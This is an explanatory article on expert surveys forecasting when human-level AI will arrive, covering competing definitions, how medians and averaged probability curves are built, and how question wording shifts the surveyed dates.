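# Expert forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and why many researchers decline to give a date

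## What "human-level AI" means in a forecast and what a date tells you

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when machines will be able to do most or all of the work that people do. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since the 1960s. People who study these forecasts call someone's beliefs about the date a "timeline". Ideally a timeline gives a probability for every year, but it is often a single number. Published forecasts range from a few years away to more than a century away, and many researchers decline to give one.

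Forecasts vary partly because "human-level AI" has no agreed meaning and people can mean quite different things by a year such as 2040. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common name for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. To interpret "AGI by 2040", a reader needs to know which event the speaker has in mind and how likely the speaker thinks it is by then.

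### Which event

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI and put the ChatGPT of that time on the lowest. It is hard to forecast a date for either, because OpenAI did not specify how much work counts as "most", and each of the five levels needs its own date. Survey designers have therefore tended to write their own definitions.

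Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013 of four groups of AI specialists and theorists. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected it to annoy people, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later regretted the word "most", because they had not fixed a share or made clear whether they meant most professions on a list or the professions that most working people have.

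The research group AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to authors at leading AI conferences, says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents were asked instead about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two milestones should fall close together, since occupations consist of tasks, yet respondents put them decades apart. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a slightly less demanding definition, which required machines to do more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a database of what current occupations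 involve, better than the median person paid to do them.

Some newer definitions leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public. It defines AGI as a commercially sold AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) for a system that matches or beats the best human experts on almost every cognitive task.

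The AI Futures Project also forecasts a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it as an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on it than have the best human team in the world with no AI.

Now take a system that does all desk work but cannot fix a pipe.

| Milestone | Work covered | Human standard | Cost limit | Does the desk-only system count? |
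|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | None stated | Depends on "most" |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | No |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | No |
| AGI, LEAP | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labor | Yes, if it is on sale, good enough and within the cost limit |
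| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | None stated | Yes, if it matches top experts |

Whether the definition includes physical work, such as fixing a pipe, could matter a good deal. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when AI would be able to wire a new home, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 17 years, while most of the other tasks on their list reached it in under ten. A system that did desk work only as well as an ordinary office employee would not meet LEAP's definition or the one for TED-AI, but it might still meet Müller and Bostrom's. So two forecasters who expect the same machines over the next thirty years can still give dates decades apart because they define human-level AI differently.

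### Feasible, in use, and out of work

AI Impacts told its respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." A single task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. Because the survey's wording sets adoption aside, FAOL could arrive while all plumbers still have their jobs.

FAOL does not require economic deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, wrongly states that it "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents may have made the same mistake, which would have pushed the FAOL dates later.

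Sarma and colleagues more helpfully split the future into three stages. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Products and workflows then include it, and finally it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. The RAND team does not assume that AI will take as long, since software spreads quickly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system could help with its own deployment.

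Measurements so far are consistent with a lag but don't show how long it will be. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found only modest effects on productivity and employment in labor force surveys and administrative data, much smaller than in experiments. It attributed this mainly to slow adjustment, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from the tools. *How Organizations Use AI* (August 2026) still described adoption by a firm as "only the beginning of deployment".

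Automating tasks doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, because an employer can hand half of someone's tasks to a machine and keep the person for the other half. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a machine can also displace a worker by being cheap and available in bulk, without matching human cognition at all. Employment figures are therefore a poor test of whether a forecast about capability has come true.

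Even forecasts strictly about capability can date different events. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder internally, before any sale. LEAP's panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so their dates include the time it takes to convince that majority. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI.

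### What a year can mean

With the event settled, a complete forecast is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Statisticians call it a cumulative distribution. Here is an invented one, from a forecaster writing at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | Chance it has happened | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | |
| 2028 | 15% | 10 points |
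| 2029 | 23% | 8 points |
| 2030 | 30% | 7 points |
| 2035 | 50% | 20 points over five years |
| 2050 | 70% | 20 points over fifteen years |
| 2100 | 85% | 15 points over fifty years |

The median year is 2035, when the curve reaches 50%. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, when the curve rises most. The forecaster could truthfully name either, but anyone who took "2028" as a confident prediction would be misled, since the forecaster sees an 85% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year. The two years differ because the curve is lopsided. The event cannot happen before today, but it could happen very late. The forecaster also gives a 15% chance to dates after 2100 and "never" combined, and because "never" is not a date, the forecast has no average date.

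"AGI in 2040" may be a median, in which case the speaker thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2040 as before it. It may be the single most likely year, which could have a probability of only a few percent and fall well before the median. Or it may be a guess with no probability attached, in which case a listener cannot tell whether AGI arriving in 2060 would surprise the speaker.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) led to a well-known confusion between a most likely year and a median. Published in April 2025, it describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. Many readers took the title as the authors' prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project,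 2026) gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. Newspapers compared the old most likely year with newer medians. For Kokotajlo, whose median in January 2026 was December 2030, that comparison gives a delay of about three and a half years, while comparing his two medians gives about two and a half.

Many dates also depend on an assumption. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that it would by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly those numbers would give an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

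A group's date also depends on how the researchers combined the individual answers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them named the years for set probabilities, and the other half named the probabilities for set years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reaches 50% as the headline figure. If one person gives 90% by 2040 and another gives 10%, the aggregate forecast is even odds by 2040, which neither of them believes. Müller and Bostrom instead collected each respondent's own even-odds year. The median was 2040, but a few extremely late answers raised the mean to 2081 (the form allowed years up to 5000).

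### Checking a forecast against events

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen.

The Brier score measures the error on each question as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Forecasters average these scores over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

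Human-level AI will arrive at most once under any given definition, so nobody can show good calibration on that question alone. Others can instead score a person's forecasts of many smaller events, or each point on a probability curve once its year has passed. The invented forecaster above gave a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. The squared error for that point will be 0.0025 if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then and 0.9025 if it has. A forecast that says only "2040" can't be scored this way because it gives no probabilities.

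One of the best-known early predictions came from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that "machines will be capable, within twenty years", of doing any work a man can do. This was a claim about feasibility, and Simon expected people to keep working wherever they had a comparative advantage. But he gave a deadline without a probability, and machines still couldn't do all human work by 1985.

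The statistician I. J. Good was more careful about the odds. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", also from 1965, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Good defined it as a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity, a higher bar than most of the definitions above. No one built one in that time, but a wrong forecast of just over 50% has a Brier score only slightly above 0.25, where lower is better, while a wrong flat assertion, if read as 100%, scores 1.

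The third prediction is the most quoted, but its attribution is the least certain. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the "general intelligence of an average human being" would exist within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine existed by 1978, when the predicted period ended.

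### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But people still do the work in most occupations. Even Lifland and colleagues, who in November 2026 expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, described it as a future system.

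## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In most surveys since 2011, AI researchers have forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and the late 2060s. For the automation of every occupation, their combined forecasts don't reach 50% until the next century. All of these answers were given before 2025, and most before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Polls of conference audiences

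In 1973 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, published an informal poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human, with the options 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50. Hardly anyone chose 5 or 10. The rest were split among the three longer periods, and "more than 50" was the most popular answer. So the field was more cautious than suggested by its best-known quotations, such as the 1970 prediction of three to eight years that *Life* attributed to Minsky.

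Later polls gave very different results depending on who was asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, the organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". Five years later, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. AI had not changed enough in five years to explain the difference. More likely, the Oxford conference attracted people who were already optimistic about progress in machine intelligence.

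Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013 shows this more clearly because they reported the results for four groups separately. They wrote to attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Each respondent gave the years by which they thought HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom defined it, had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The medians were as follows.

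| Group | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median usually quoted from this poll, 2040, is also the median for attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 answers. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. 2050 better represents the opinion of established AI researchers in 2013, though it is based on answers from 29 people.

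### Larger samples, 2016 to 2019

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several collaborators ran the first round of ESPAI in 2016. They wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 352 people answered, about one in five. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls them "a large, representative sample of AI experts". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, in AI Impacts' stricter sense, by 2061 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2136. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, compared with about 74 years for those who had taken it in North America.

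The result attracted wide attention outside the field. Grace recalls in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected that Müller and Bostrom had polled the wrong people. He wrote to the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and 80 replied. He asked them when "superintelligence" would arrive, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of respondents saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

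Most of the fellows' replies are compatible with the dates in Müller and Bostrom's table, although the quarter who answered "never" do disagree with them. A fellow who thought 2050 the most likely date would have had to tick "more than 25 years", as would one who expected it to take five centuries. The fellows were also asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than HLMI.

In 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, put Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to about 300 researchers in AI and robotics and some 550 readers of an online article about AI. The AI experts' median year for even odds of HLMI was 2061, 22 years later than the readers' median of 2039. It was also 21 years later than the median for Müller and Bostrom's pooled sample. Since the definition was the same, that difference probably comes mostly from the choice of respondents.

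*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) comes closest of these surveys to asking when machines will be able to do most human jobs. Its 2018 survey covered attendees of ICML, IJCAI (a broad AI conference) and a conference on human-level AI. It asked about shares of "all tasks that humans are currently paid to do" rather than a single threshold. The median respondent thought that machines could already feasibly do 21.5% of those tasks, and expected 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do 90% of the tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068.

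The respondents expected machines to take as long to go from 90% of paid tasks to 99% as to go from about a fifth to 90%. If that is roughly right, a survey that requires machines to do *every* task mostly measures how long the last few tasks will take to automate. An economy in which machines could do 90% of today's paid tasks would be very different from ours, and these respondents expected it 25 years before the 99% mark. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, answers varied by audience, and people at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were surer of them.

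In late 2019 another group surveyed 296 machine learning researchers, using the definition described earlier, which covers more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the combined forecast reached 50% in 2060, 17 years later than Gruetzemacher and colleagues had found for a similar share of tasks a year before. The two surveys used different wording ("feasibly automated" is vaguer than "better than the median worker"), and only the earlier one recruited at a conference devoted to human-level AI.

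The 2019 team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, which is rare in this literature. That group's combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but the result gives no sign that progress between 2016 and 2019 had made them expect it sooner, though their forecasts for several nearer milestones did move earlier.

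### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, and again in October 2023. The 2023 round added four leading venues: ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts gathered the names of everyone who had published at any of the six venues the year before and found email addresses for 92% of them, just over 20,000 people. It first ran a pilot, offering payment to one batch of about a thousand researchers but not to another. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. The survey received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses, and was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, as far as AI Impacts knew.

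Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, so the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from 1,714 people and the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) from a different 774. Most of the wording stayed the same across the three rounds, so the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) can show change over time better than the other surveys can.

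| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037. In every round, the forecast date for a 50% chance of FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), at least partly because the two questions differ. Older articles often give 2059 as the 2022 round's date for a 50% chance of HLMI, because AI Impacts later corrected its code and data, which shifted the result by a year.

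These figures are averages over people who disagree widely. Grace and colleagues plotted a random sample of individual forecasts behind the average curve, and the individual curves spread across most of the chart. The band of statistical uncertainty around the average narrowed in 2023 only because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average more precise. The band doesn't measure how much respondents agreed with each other. They may not have realised how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

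The same survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 people dating each one. For 33 of them, the combined forecast gave at least even odds of feasibility within ten years. Besides wiring a house, the exceptions were mostly research. Respondents expected it to take 12 years before AI could replicate a high-quality machine learning paper and 19 before it could research and write one. Theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal would take 22 years, and long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, would take 27. (These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.)

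That last figure seems inconsistent with the headline forecast. It gives machines even odds of solving such a problem by 2050, while the headline gives them even odds of doing every task better than human workers, presumably including mathematicians, by 2047. Both forecasts could be right, because human mathematicians might also have failed to solve the remaining problems by then. I suspect few respondents had this in mind, and most never had to reconcile the two answers because each respondent answered only some of the questions.

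AI Impacts also asked the FAOL group to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The largest number, 91 people, named jobs in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, which includes their own. Life, physical and social science came next with 77, then healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. AI researchers may know better than others what is hard about their work, or people in general may find their own job the hardest to imagine a machine doing.

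Most respondents did not expect HLMI to lead immediately to machines vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that such machines would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question a decade earlier and got medians of 10% and 75%. Opinion on this question seems to have been fairly stable, while the forecast dates for HLMI itself shifted.

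### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier in the same fourteen months. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google and Anthropic released rival chatbots, and many prominent researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI.

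Grace and colleagues checked whether something other than a change of opinion could explain the shifts. The 2023 round drew on four additional venues, but people from those venues held much the same views as people from NeurIPS and ICML. Chance is an unlikely cause, since both shifts were statistically significant among the respondents for whom the team ran the test. Question format doesn't explain the change either. Respondents whose version of the question tends to produce later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, still closer than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds, and the events of that year are the obvious reason, although the survey didn't ask them why.

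The change was much smaller for specific tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. The shift was smaller partly because a task expected within ten years cannot move thirteen years closer. But it was also smaller in proportion. The wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third, from about 38 years to 24, whereas one year is about a tenth or a fifth of the wait for a task less than ten years away. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 had a later date in 2023, even though the date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier.

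ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general sense of how far AI had to go more than it changed their view of any particular obstacle. If so, the 13-year shift reflects a change of mood as well as new evidence about specific abilities. The shift could still be right, because a system that can do many things passably without being built for each one is evidence about generality that a list of separate tasks could easily miss.

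The 48-year shift in FAOL needs more caution than the shift in HLMI because the FAOL curve is so flat. In the 2023 forecast, the probability of FAOL rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, raising everyone's probability by ten points would bring the 50% date forward by about twenty years. The same change would bring the HLMI date forward by only about five years, because the HLMI curve rises from 10% to 50% in twenty years. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164, during a period of steady progress in AI. A date that swings this much is a poor guide to when full automation will happen, although it does show that many respondents thought it was very far off.

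AI Impacts also used a third method, which did not require respondents to name a date. It asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projected the same pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Allowing for that would bring the date closer. But the median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, a short period to base a two-decade projection on.

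Regional differences had narrowed by 2023 but remained. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

### Surveys since 2023

Sarma and colleagues, reviewing the field in April 2026, still gave 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI, based on the 2023 survey. The survey was by then two and a half years old, and AI had advanced very quickly since.

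AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024, with more than a thousand researchers who had published at top conferences, and published the report in September 2026. According to the writer Benjamin Todd's essay *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the report reflects their views at the end of 2024.

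Other recent surveys have measured researchers' attitudes to AGI without asking for a year. In March 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. This result is about how AGI might be built, not when, though journalists often cite it as evidence that researchers think AGI is far away. Someone who doubts scaling could still expect AGI by 2032 because they expect a new idea before then, while someone who thinks scaling will work could expect the necessary computing power to take until 2060 to build.

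The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. By early 2025 the leading companies were still training larger models on more text, but they were also using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, and letting models reason at length before answering. A respondent who counted these as current approaches was rejecting much more than one who had in mind only larger models and more data. So the 76% is good evidence of widespread doubt at the time, but it is unclear exactly which methods the respondents doubted.

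*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Earlier surveys had found less support for this. In the 2023 ESPAI, 675 people answered a question on the best pace for humanity's future, and about 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control such systems fully. The questions are too different to show how far opinion has moved. The answers also do not show when researchers expect AGI, because a researcher might want to slow down either because AGI looks close or because existing systems already do harm.

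## How question wording and statistics move the surveyed date

The 2023 round of ESPAI randomly assigned each researcher one version of a question. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for researchers asked about tasks and in 2116 for those asked about occupations. The groups should have held similar opinions on average, so most of this 69-year difference must come from the questions.

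Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the numbers respondents entered. The table shows the median answer to each question. In the first three rows, respondents gave a date for a set probability (the fixed-probabilities format), and in the last three they gave a probability for a set period (the fixed-years format).

| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
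|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap between tasks and occupations is already there, in both formats, before anyone fits a curve. (The 40 in the last row goes back to a mistake in an earlier round, which AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

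### Tasks and occupations

The FAOL date was 75 years later than the HLMI date in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should fall close together. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap".

Random assignment shows that the occupation questions produce later dates, but it doesn't show which feature of them is responsible, because the two sets of questions differed in several ways.

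Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or bans. This could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. The combined FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast is already above 50%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think it more than 60% likely to stop machines from reaching human level by 2051. Few researchers are likely to expect that.

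Another possibility is that people picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Grace and colleagues suggested this in their preprint, based on interviews they held to test the questions. The rest of the survey gives it little support. Respondents expected that a machine would be able to wire a house within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI, and the jobs they named as the last to be automated were most often in computing or science. However, wiring a house is only one physical task, and others may be harder.

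Respondents may have been thinking of jobs that people will want other people to do. Under both definitions, they were supposed to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as in serving on a jury, but some may not have. In *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), Mowshowitz suggested that the gap would make sense if respondents expected humans to bar AI from at least one job. This is close to the misreading mentioned earlier, in which people take FAOL to require adoption. Both ideas remain guesses because nobody asked the respondents what they had imagined.

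The order of the questions may also matter. Before the FAOL group gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for four: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. Anyone who has just written "80 years" for the hardest job they can think of can't write "25 years" for all jobs without contradicting themselves. The HLMI group had no such questions, and may never have thought about the hardest task.

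The most telling evidence is that the combined forecast for AI researchers, like the one for surgeons, is later than the forecast for HLMI. Forecasting a date for one job doesn't require finding the hardest job in the economy, and AI research involves little physical work. A different set of respondents thought that a machine could research and write a good machine learning paper in 19 years, well before it could replace an AI researcher. The job involves more than writing papers, but HLMI includes the rest of the job too. So researchers seem to find it harder to imagine a machine taking over a whole job than doing all of its tasks, even when the job is their own.

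If so, the two dates contradict each other. Mowshowitz would keep 2047 and treat 2116 as meaningful only in comparison with answers to the same question in other years. He points out that, taken together, the dates describe a world in which machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations without taking over the last few jobs. This is a good argument that the dates are inconsistent, but a weaker one for preferring 2047. The FAOL group had at least thought about some actual jobs before answering, while the HLMI group had not.

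AI Impacts could run an experiment to distinguish between some of these explanations. It could ask a random half of respondents about the four occupations before the HLMI question, or ask the same people both questions and let them explain any difference.

### Naming a date or naming a probability

The format of the question has a smaller but still large effect. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2040 among the 875 people who named dates, and in 2057 among the 837 who named probabilities. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI.

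The same thing happens with narrower questions. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median answer was even odds that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who named years for fixed probabilities, about 85% named an earlier year for even odds. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format gave later dates in all three rounds. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

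One possible cause is that the years on the form suggest a range. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take 10 to mean "soon" and 40 to mean "late", and spread their probabilities to match. The fixed-probabilities format asks for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, which is awkward for anyone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the event never happens. Respondents could type "never". Because AI Impacts recorded that answer as 100 million years, the averages that Adamczewski reports imply that at most about one in a hundred people gave it for a 90% chance of FAOL. When Etzioni's form offered "never" as an option for superintelligence, a quarter of the AAAI fellows chose it. The event and the respondents were different, but the comparison suggests that people are more willing to say "never" when they can tick a box for it.

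The question format can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, since that gap appears in both formats. The format also seems to matter less for FAOL at the one point where the two formats can be compared directly. The median date for a 10% chance was 40 years away, and the median chance within 50 years was 10%.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability. It first removes answers that make no sense, such as a lower probability for a later year, and corrects obvious slips, such as "2033" entered in a box meant for a number of years.

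Each person's curve is a gamma distribution, one of a standard family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have no upper limit. The probability density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve in time. For each person, AI Impacts picks the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

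A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This adds only 0.01 to the squared error that the fitting method minimizes, even though it cuts the respondent's doubt from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. However, the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, because most people's original curves had fitted well enough.

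The averaging matters much more. For each future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities. Suppose there are just two experts. Expert A's median is 10 years away and expert B's is 100 years away, and both have exponential curves (the gamma curve with k = 1). After t years, A gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/10) and B gives 1 − 2^(−t/100). Their average is 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1,

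which happens at t ≈ 26. By then A's probability is 83.5% and B's is 16.5%. The midpoint of their medians is 55 years, more than twice as far away.

| Probability | Expert A | Expert B | Midpoint of A's and B's years | Averaged curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 15 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 100 years | 55 years | 26 years |
| 80% | 23 years | 232 years | 128 years | 132 years |
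| 90% | 33 years | 332 years | 183 years | 232 years |

The averaged curve rises early because A is nearly certain the event will happen within a few decades, which brings the average close to 50% whatever B thinks. After that, any further rise comes almost entirely from B. An averaged curve therefore mostly reflects the people who expect the event soonest in its early part and those who expect it last in its later part.

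Among respondents asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years, the median answer was 2%, but the mean was 12% because a minority gave much higher numbers. The published forecast of a 10% chance by 2037, only 14 years after the survey, depends heavily on that minority's answers. The averaged FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents give FAOL little chance even over several centuries.

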